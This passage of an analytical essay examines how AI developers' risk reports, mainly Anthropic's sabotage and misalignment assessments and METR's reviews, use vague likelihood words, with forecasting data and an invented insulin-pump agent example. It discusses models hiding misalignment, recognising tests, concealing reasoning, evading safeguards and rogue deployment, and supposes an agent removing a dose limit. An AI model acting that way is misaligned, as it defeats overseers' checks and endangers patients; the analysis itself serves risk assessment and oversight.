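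Anthropic then divides the remaining risk by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as a product of three terms, roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. The next table arranges the main claims this way.

| Type of misalignment | Is it present? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
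| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in some contexts only | No separate main claim | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most contexts ("pervasive") | Very unlikely | No separate main claim | Somewhat likely |

The argument is weakest for pervasive misalignment, because the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work and a model that pursued dangerous goals everywhere could presumably do great harm. The reassurance therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

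Anthropic supports that claim with four weaker ones. Its experience with earlier models suggests that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and so do its tests of the finished models. Its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", as does an examination of how the company trained the models in question.

Several pieces of weak evidence can together justify a strong conclusion. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and takes "unlikely" to mean 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 40 percent (odds of 2 to 3). If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1 to 36. That is a probability of about 3 percent, which could fairly be described as "very unlikely."

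If the evidence overlaps, much of this gain disappears. Part of Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably comes from tests similar to those it ran on the new ones, so a flaw in the tests could undermine two of the four claims together. Such a flaw could arise if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the limitations of its assessment. If the four pieces of evidence counted as only one "unlikely" and one "somewhat unlikely", the combined odds would be 1 to 6, or about 14 percent.

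### What happens when words are multiplied

Ambiguity grows when a calculation multiplies several terms rated in words. If a risk is the product of three terms rated "low", and "low" could reasonably mean anything from 1 to 10 percent, the risk could be anywhere from one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) to one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The tenfold range for each term becomes a thousandfold range for the risk. These percentages are illustrative, and Anthropic has not assigned them to its terms.

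A reader who takes "low" to mean 10 percent in the first term will probably take it to mean 10 percent in the other two, so high readings of some terms are unlikely to cancel low readings of others. Some readers are therefore quite likely to arrive at the extremes of the range. If they had yearly rates in mind, the lowest estimate would fall on the border of "beyond extremely unlikely" on the Department of Energy's scale, and the highest would fall well inside "unlikely".

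For known misalignment, the first term is about 1, because Anthropic has already observed such cases. If the other two terms were both "low" in the same sense, the product would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The claim about safeguards may be weaker than that, because it is that they are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers of climate reports typically took "likely" to mean about 67 percent, which would leave a one in three chance that the safeguards fail.

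Each term also has to be conditional on the ones before it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of hidden misalignment, a 10 percent chance that it leads to an attempt at serious harm, and a 10 percent chance that safeguards fail against an ordinary fault. The product is 1 in 10,000. But a model that had hidden its goals from its developers' tests might also be better than average at getting past their safeguards. If the safeguards failed against such a model 80 percent of the time, the risk would be eight times as high. Anthropic makes some allowance for this, since it calls its safeguards "likely" to work against misalignment that is known or limited to some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to work against pervasive misalignment. The size of that allowance depends on what probability "somewhat likely" stands for.

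The products for the different types must then be added to the risks covered by Claims 7 and 8, and the largest will dominate the total. If three types contributed one in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000, and reducing the first two further would barely change it. When every product is described as "low", a reader cannot tell which is largest. Dividing the risk into eight pathways also creates the splitting problem, because eight small risks can add up to one that deserves a higher rating.

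The list of pathways has also changed. The pilot listed nine, including one in which a model deliberately leaks Anthropic's proprietary information to damage the company. Anthropic considered itself least able to rule out that pathway, and it is not among the eight listed in February. Dropping it from an assessment of catastrophic risk is defensible, because Anthropic had described it as the furthest from direct catastrophic harm. But Claim 7 depends on having the right list, and care with the other terms would not make up for omitting a pathway that mattered.

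### Did the risk rise, or did confidence fall?

Anthropic said it moved to "low" in August because of general uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems.

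These explanations are compatible. The incidents did not come close to a catastrophe, so they may not have changed any one term in the argument much, but they showed that the company could be wrong about what its models were doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not know about this case in February, when it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

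Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a likelihood rating. Suppose an analyst thinks 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 are equally plausible. The average is about 1 in 2,700. If the analyst becomes less sure, and the lowest and highest values spread out to one in a million and 1 in 100, the middle estimate stays the same but the average rises to about 1 in 300, roughly nine times as high. Allowing for flawed arguments, as Ord and colleagues recommend, has the same effect.

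On this interpretation, the August rating is still about likelihood. Anthropic's arguments supported "very low", and the company raised the rating to "low" to allow for the possibility that those arguments were wrong. That would make the rating better founded than one that assumed the arguments were right.

The word could also reflect lower confidence. Anthropic may have thought the risk was about the same as before but no longer felt justified in saying so firmly. In February, it had stated level and confidence separately, rating novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". An August rating of "very low, but with substantial uncertainty" would have followed the same pattern. Because Anthropic changed the level instead, readers had to work out from the text whether the danger had grown or the evidence had weakened.

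The models had changed too. The August assessment centred on Mythos 5 and Model 2, and according to Axios, Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best Mythos model. The threat's name also changed, from "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The two ratings may therefore differ partly because they rate different things.

It is unclear what the change from "very low" to "low" was meant to lead to. In February, Anthropic reasoned that risks were "low" for all four threats and that its continued development of AI therefore passed a cost-benefit test for society. That reasoning has no threshold between the two ratings. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly.

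### A safeguard that was not running

Another rating changed in August because of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. The company uses classifiers, which are automatic filters, to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the gap in this protection lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million chats with contractors. After finding the gap, the company retroactively raised its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, though not above "low".

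The gap was open when Anthropic issued its February rating of "very low but not negligible", and the company had listed the filters among the protections supporting that rating. In the terms of the Department of Energy's procedure, the analysts had made a mitigated rating that credited a control missing from part of the facility. Discovering the gap did not change the actual danger in February, but Anthropic corrected its estimate of that danger, as a laboratory should if it finds that a ventilation filter was never installed.

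Publicly correcting an old rating is useful because it gives outsiders a rare chance to see how an earlier judgment held up. But it also makes the misalignment rating harder to interpret, because both ratings rose in the same document for different reasons. One rose because a known safeguard had not covered all the traffic, which calls for repairing the safeguard and checking for similar gaps. The other rose because of general uncertainty, which calls for better evidence. A reader who saw only that both ratings had risen could not tell which response each needed.

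### What outside reviewers could check

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has reviewed several of these reports. The reviews are the best evidence of what Anthropic gains by writing out its arguments, because a reviewer can accept the final rating and still find fault with the reasoning behind it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 16 claims from the pilot and grades them on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found a significant weakness in the reasoning for three claims and a significant gap in the information for three, but none was serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

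Some of the disagreements were about testable claims. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, thought Opus 4 might manage many hour-long software tasks if someone spent enough, for instance by running it 1,000 times and taking a vote on the answers. METR did not think this made sabotage much more likely, partly because the method would be so expensive. They could debate this claim because it was stated in minutes of work, but nobody could have tested "very low" in a similar way.

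METR also objected to vagueness. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and the reviewers asked how complex. They suggested stating the length of task that the model could not carry out in secret. They also asked Anthropic to identify the evidence its conclusion depended on, so that readers would know which results, if different, would change the rating.

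Before publishing its report, Anthropic revised it to address many of the issues METR had raised. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 issues were new.

METR's agreement with Anthropic's rating is less informative about the size of the risk. METR calls the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary, and later calls the risk from the model's use inside Anthropic "very low". These statements could both be true, because the second covers fewer uses. But METR gave no range for either term, so it could agree with Anthropic's rating and still have in mind a risk ten times larger or smaller than Anthropic does.

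METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the separate report on Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR was much more critical of another part of the February *Risk Report*, on the danger that AI might automate research and speed it up too quickly for society to cope. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion.

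Going by the contents list of the February edition, Anthropic spent about 45 pages on sabotage and about five on automated research, yet rated the two risks almost identically. A longer argument isn't necessarily better, and a short one may be enough for a model that is plainly incapable of something. Still, a reader of the summary table would have had no reason to trust one rating less than the other. After the criticism, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

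METR reviewed the August edition in two parts. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument about the eight pathways. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the outcome as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. The August argument divides its risks into types and terms, which makes it more formal than the pilot's, but doubts remained about how Anthropic had reached its answer.

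The October reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence much better than whether that evidence was complete. This matters because, as with the missing classifiers, a reviewer who read a sound argument about a filter would not have learned that the filter was off. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any passage, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same during its checks.

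For METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and its private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models that existed on July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk. Both findings can be true because a warning threshold is supposed to be reached while the danger is still small. A reader who took "low" to mean that nothing had changed would have missed the more urgent finding.

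Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may be good at spotting gaps in an argument, but the assessment is partly meant to establish whether the model can be trusted, so the model's approval cannot replace an outside check.

Written arguments have also brought out facts that a bare rating would have hidden. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of the series but changed his mind after reading the August edition, because Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company that published only a rating of "low" could have left out the filter gap without anyone noticing.

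### Can "low" be compared between companies?

A customer or regulator who wants to know whether one developer's models are riskier than another's cannot tell from Anthropic's ratings alone. OpenAI's capability levels can't be used as comparable risk ratings because they leave out likelihood.

An outside assessor can at least examine several companies under one definition. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the risk of rogue deployment, in which agents operate outside their developer's control, from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Using the same dates and scenario throughout removes two of the ambiguities in the company's own ratings.

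The result still could not be compared directly with Anthropic's rating for sabotage, which covered eight pathways, only one of them a persistent rogue deployment inside the company. If METR called the risk of rogue deployment "low" and Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low", both could be correct if METR were rating the chance that agents start a rogue deployment and Anthropic the chance that one contributes to a catastrophe. If both were rating the same outcome, one of them would probably be wrong, because the risk from all eight pathways cannot be lower than the risk from one.

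## Would numbers or a repaired scale do better?

Numerical forecasts usually carry more information than a few categories, but the best evidence for this comes from political events whose outcomes were known within months. For AI failures that nobody has seen, numbers are mainly useful for combining estimates and finding where people disagree. An organisation that prefers categories can get part of that benefit by repairing its scale, though each repair takes extra work and some can mislead in new ways.

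### What rounding does to forecasts

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyses 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 of these questions. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a category, as if the forecaster could only choose a word, and measured how much accuracy fell.

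They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A 60 percent forecast scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse scores became after rounding, using the median across questions.

| Forecasters | Seven categories recommended to US intelligence analysts | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
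|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding forecasts to seven categories made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when the scale had only two or three categories, or when the forecasts came from superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year. Superforecasters lost more accuracy because their forecasts were often close to 0 or 100 percent and right. Suppose a superforecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen, for a score of 0.0004. Rounding to the lowest of three categories would change the forecast to about 17 percent, the middle of that category, and the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times worse.

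Forecasters who had received an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, could use more categories reliably. Education and numeracy made almost no difference once the researchers allowed for overall accuracy.

The study probably understates what a real report loses by using words. Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers to the middle of a range, which assumes that the reader knows the range. Many readers in Budescu's experiments misinterpreted the words even with the ranges printed beside them.

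### Why the result may not carry over to rare failures

The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14 percent. The Department of Energy's three lowest categories all fall between 0 and 1 percent, so the study provides little evidence about whether analysts can tell them apart.

Friedman and colleagues' results do give a reason to be cautious about very low estimates. When the researchers looked only at forecasts in the lowest and highest of the seven categories, rounding improved the median result for forecasters as a whole by 0.5 percent, or by 7.5 percent under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Many people had evidently gone closer to certainty than their knowledge justified. Superforecasters had not, since rounding made their median result in these categories 32 percent worse. So some people can make useful distinctions near zero,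 but a company would need a record of someone's forecasts to know whether that person is one of them.

Such a record is hard to build for rare events. If one analyst gives an event a 1 in 1,000 chance and another gives it 1 in 10,000, and nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.00000001, which are both nearly perfect. Scoring 3,000 similar forecasts would begin to separate the analysts, because the first would expect three events and the second 0.3. Nobody has 3,000 similar AI catastrophes to forecast. The forecasts in the study were also made, on average, only 76 days before the question closed.

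The study is not strong evidence against the Department of Energy's scale either. Each category on that scale spans the same factor rather than the same number of percentage points. An analyst who replaced every "unlikely" accident's frequency with 1 in 1,000 per year would be wrong by at most a factor of ten. That error matters a great deal when comparing two safeguards, but it hardly affects the distinction between a yearly accident and one expected once in a million years.

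### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked for numerical forecasts of events that have no historical record. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. A post by the institute and Hadshar gives their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

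| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

To rate these forecasts on the Department of Energy's scale, an analyst must convert them to yearly frequencies. If the frequency r is constant over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the experts' median gives 1 − (1 − r)⁷⁸ = 0.03, so r is about 0.0004 per year, or 1 in 2,600. For superforecasters, r is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The experts' forecast is therefore "unlikely" and the superforecasters' is "extremely unlikely".

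Those two labels omit most of the information in the groups' estimates. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but the labels "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" would fit any ratio from just over 1 to 10,000. The labels also hide how risk adds up over time, since an "unlikely" event could have anywhere from a 0.8 percent to a 54 percent chance of happening by 2100. At one summit for people who work on existential risks, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. That is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of about 0.004, which the scale would still label "unlikely".

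Both labels sound reassuring for a harm this large. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is about 400,000 lives a year at the superforecasters' rate and about 3 million at the experts' rate.

A constant rate also describes the forecasters' beliefs poorly. Subtracting each group's earlier median from its later one gives a rough rate for each period.

| Period | Experts, per year | Category | Superforecasters, per year | Category |
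|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2030 | 0.00003 | Extremely unlikely | 0.0000001 | Beyond extremely unlikely |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.0005 | Unlikely | 0.00001 | Extremely unlikely |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.0004 | Unlikely | 0.00007 | Extremely unlikely |

Each group's estimate moved up a category after 2030. The groups disagreed most about the near future, with estimates that differed 200-fold for extinction by 2030 and eightfold for extinction by 2100.

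Medians hide a wide spread of answers. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's answers on extinction caused by AI into yearly rates. Among the nonzero answers, the geometric mean (an average suited to numbers that differ by large factors) was about 5 in 100,000 per year. The fifth percentile was about 1 in 100 million, which is about 4,500 times lower and falls one category down, in "beyond extremely unlikely".

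Later surveys have produced higher figures, partly because they asked about smaller disasters. Experts in the Delphi study gave AI misalignment a 9 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic efforts, with the threshold set at a million deaths or comparable damage. That is about 0.02 per year, or "anticipated". In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.35 percent, or about 0.0004 per year. Because the surveys differ in date, respondents and threshold, the forty-fold difference in annual rates does not measure how much experts' concern grew.

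### What numbers make possible

Numbers let people find out why they disagree. One explanation for the gap in the tournament is that superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than experts did. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (defined in the survey as AI that could cheaply replace human labour) existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about timing explained a small part of it at most. The comparison is rough because the organisers worded the two questions slightly differently, but it would have been impossible if the groups had answered "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely".

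Groups can also average numbers. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the group's median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals, by contrast, failed to beat simple rules such as assuming nothing would change.

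Numbers also let readers see how far off a forecast was. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI did so in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. If both groups had written "unlikely", readers could not have told which was further off.

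Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. The results therefore do not show that the experts were also right about extinction. Scoring can test forecasts of the events that lead up to a catastrophe, such as when a capability arrives, but it cannot establish whose estimate of the catastrophe to trust.

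Vague wording can seriously mislead people who have to act on it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro's government at about 30 percent. Their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took that to mean the odds were good. Friedman and colleagues use this example to show that a rough number, even one based on judgment, can prevent a basic misunderstanding.

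### What numbers can get wrong

The usual objection to numbers is that they look calculated even when someone made them up. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council gave this reason for using words, saying that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". A reader may remember "3 percent" and forget that it is the median of 29 people's guesses. But a rating in words still rests on a guess, and the reader can no longer tell what was guessed.

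A respondent's estimate can depend more on how the question is asked than on their opinion. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed US college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Converted to yearly rates, the first estimate is "unlikely" and the second is "beyond extremely unlikely". Experts with firm views may be less affected by the change of format, but nobody had tested this.

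Stating numbers does not make people agree, either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side in a forecasting tournament moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views once they were unlikely to be proved wrong.

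Splitting a catastrophe into steps can make its estimated probability easier to examine. Joe Carlsmith, whose forecast Hadshar includes for comparison, estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in unintended, high-impact ways by 2070.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems able to plan and seek power | 65% |
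| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion | 65% |

The product is about 14 percent, and Carlsmith put the risk of the worst outcomes at 5 percent. A critic can object to one step instead of the whole estimate. But small differences compound, and someone who halved each probability would get 0.8 percent, a sixteenth of the original product.

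Newer models have the same problem. In the earlier power-grid example, the 2025 method of Wisakanto and colleagues gave a probability of about 1 in 17,000 for a chain of five steps. Suppose the assessors are sure of the first step but think each of the other four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four are too high or too low together, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 200, and the risk level anywhere from 1 to 5 on the method's scale of 0 to 9.

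That range is the worst case for how the errors combine. Krisper recommends giving each input as a range and running a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every step, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the four errors were independent, high draws would often offset low ones, and most results would fall between about 1 in 150,000 and 1 in 1,900, or risk levels 2 to 4. But the simulation cannot show whether the errors are independent. An assessor who underestimates what AI systems can do might underestimate both how many attackers will use them and how often the safeguards fail.

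As a compromise for security threats, Rozell proposes that analysts build a very simple numerical model containing only the essential factors, and that managers combine its result with written descriptions and their own judgment. If there isn't time even for that, he prefers plain expert judgment to a matrix, because everyone can see that the judgment is subjective. For a novel AI failure, a model with a few inputs that analysts can justify may be more useful than one with many inputs they made up.

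### Repairing the scale

Many organisations will keep their categories because staff know them and regulators ask for them. Seven changes would fix most of the defects described earlier.

The easiest repair is to print the numerical range beside every likelihood word, to discourage readers from supplying their own meanings. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that interpretations matched the official scheme more closely when people saw numbers, or words with numbers, than when they saw words alone. However, a rating such as "unlikely (0.01 to 1 percent per year)" may look calculated, so the rater should also record where it came from.

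A rating also needs a period and a unit, such as "per year, across all customers", so that nobody confuses the risk of a single run with the risk over a product's whole lifetime. The rater must then forecast how much people will use the system, which a developer may not know before release. If that forecast is off by a factor of ten, the estimated frequency will be too.

If the evidence doesn't show which of two categories applies, the rater can give both, as in "extremely unlikely to unlikely". This avoids the false precision of a single cell. However, a manager with a limited budget still has to choose which end of the range to act on, so the organisation should decide this in advance, for example by letting the upper end determine the controls. Cautious raters may also give ranges so wide that they can never be wrong.

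Terje Aven, a risk researcher whose work Rozell cites, recommends judging **strength of knowledge** separately from likelihood. Knowledge is weak if the assumptions are major simplifications, reliable data are lacking, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well. It is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the process is well understood. A pump failure estimated from 30 years of records and an AI failure estimated in a meeting could both be rated "unlikely", with the knowledge rated "strong" for the pump and "weak" for the AI.

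This would have let Anthropic show in August whether its higher misalignment rating reflected more danger or less confidence. But readers can mistake strength of knowledge for likelihood. Friedman and colleagues describe a 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election. Its guidelines explained 14 likelihood terms, but its key judgments used only levels of confidence. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, so "high confidence" does not by itself mean "probably true".

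Closing the top of the severity scale prevents ten deaths and 10,000 deaths from getting the same rating. But if each category spans a factor of ten, the table needs ten severity levels to run from one death to the world's population. That makes it large, and raters may have no basis for choosing between a million deaths and 10 million. Krisper's alternative is a loss exceedance curve, which graphs the chance that losses will exceed each possible amount. It needs no severity categories, but someone has to estimate the whole curve.

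Analysts can make a risk look smaller by splitting it into several scenarios. The organisation can prevent this by reporting a total for all scenarios with the same outcome. The analyst has to avoid counting an event twice, and the total covers only the scenarios someone thought of. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so a total may give a false impression of completeness.

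The last repair is to decide where the strongest controls are required from the unmitigated harm alone, as the Department of Energy does for large radiation doses. This protects people when a very low frequency estimate rests on a flawed argument. But it can be expensive, because someone with enough imagination can describe a way for almost any general-purpose AI system to contribute to a catastrophe. The rule works only if the organisation also has a plausibility test, as the Department does, and applies it without relying on the safeguards under review.

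### One scenario rated twice

In an invented example, a company makes insulin pumps for 50,000 patients and wants an AI agent to write and install their software updates. The company considers this failure scenario: "To clear an error message, the agent removes the limit on the dose, the human reviewer misses the change, and pumps give patients fatal overdoses."

The company uses the Department of Energy's example matrix and counts one to nine deaths as "moderate" and ten or more as "high". It requires new controls before launch for a class I risk, extra monitoring for class II, and nothing for class III.

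For a single-cell rating, the analyst notes that the agent completed 3,000 simulated updates without removing a limit. By the rule of three, the chance of this mistake is at most about 1 in 1,000 per update. According to the company's records, reviewers miss 1 serious error in 20, so the combined chance is 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005, which falls in the "extremely unlikely" category. The analyst expects doctors to raise the alarm after about three deaths, which makes the severity "moderate". These ratings put the risk in class III, so the agent can start work without further precautions.

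The analyst then rates the scenario again with the repairs. The company sends out 20 updates a year, so the frequency is 0.001 per year, not 0.00005. That frequency counts as "unlikely", which moves the risk to class II. The chance of at least one such accident over the planned five years of use is about 0.5 percent.

Extending the severity scale makes the analyst consider what happens if the alarm comes too late. Suppose one faulty update in 20 would kill about 2,000 people. This outcome has a frequency of 0.00005 per year, which rates as "extremely unlikely", and it also falls in class II. But it accounts for about 97 percent of expected deaths, and the single-cell rating left it out.

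The analyst also finds three other ways the agent could cause mass overdoses, such as confusing two units of measurement. If each is as likely as the first, the total frequency is 0.0002 per year. Mass overdose is now "unlikely" and "high", which puts it in class I, so the company has to add controls before launch.

| Rating | Frequency | Likelihood | Severity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cell | 0.00005 per update | Extremely unlikely | Moderate | III |
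| With the right unit | 0.001 per year | Unlikely | Moderate | II |
| The rare large outcome | 0.00005 per year | Extremely unlikely | High | II |
| All four routes to it | 0.0002 per year | Unlikely | High | I |

These figures are uncertain mainly because the agent's true rate of mistakes is poorly known. It could be 1 in 100,000 per update, or 1 in 50 if the simulated updates were unlike real ones. The total for mass overdose therefore ranges from 0.000002 to 0.004 per year, or from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely", and the class is either II or I. The analyst rates the knowledge about reviewers as strong and the knowledge about the agent as weak. From these ratings, the company can see that more realistic tests of the agent would be more useful than another study of its reviewers.

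The company could have reached the same decision without any of these frequencies. One faulty update that reached every pump could kill thousands of people, so the rule about unmitigated consequences requires a control that limits the harm. The company decides to send each update to 100 patients for two days before anyone else gets it. If overdoses appear in that time, the worst case falls from 50,000 deaths to 100. A scale with no open-ended top category would show this improvement, but the company's original matrix would not, because it rates both 100 and 50,000 deaths as "high".

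The new control delays every update by two days, including urgent fixes for security flaws, and it does nothing about a fault that appears only on the third day. The company may also want a dose limit built into the pump that no software can change.

If the analyst had used the worst case for the single-cell rating, or had corrected only the unit, the scenario would have been in class II, which still required only monitoring. In this example, the decision changed only when the analyst added up the scenarios or looked at the harm without safeguards. The ranges and the strength-of-knowledge rating showed where to look for better evidence, but did not change what the company had to do before launch.

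If the agent could change only the language on the pump's screen, and a separate chip kept it from altering the dose, the company would launch whether or not the analyst spent days on the same repairs.
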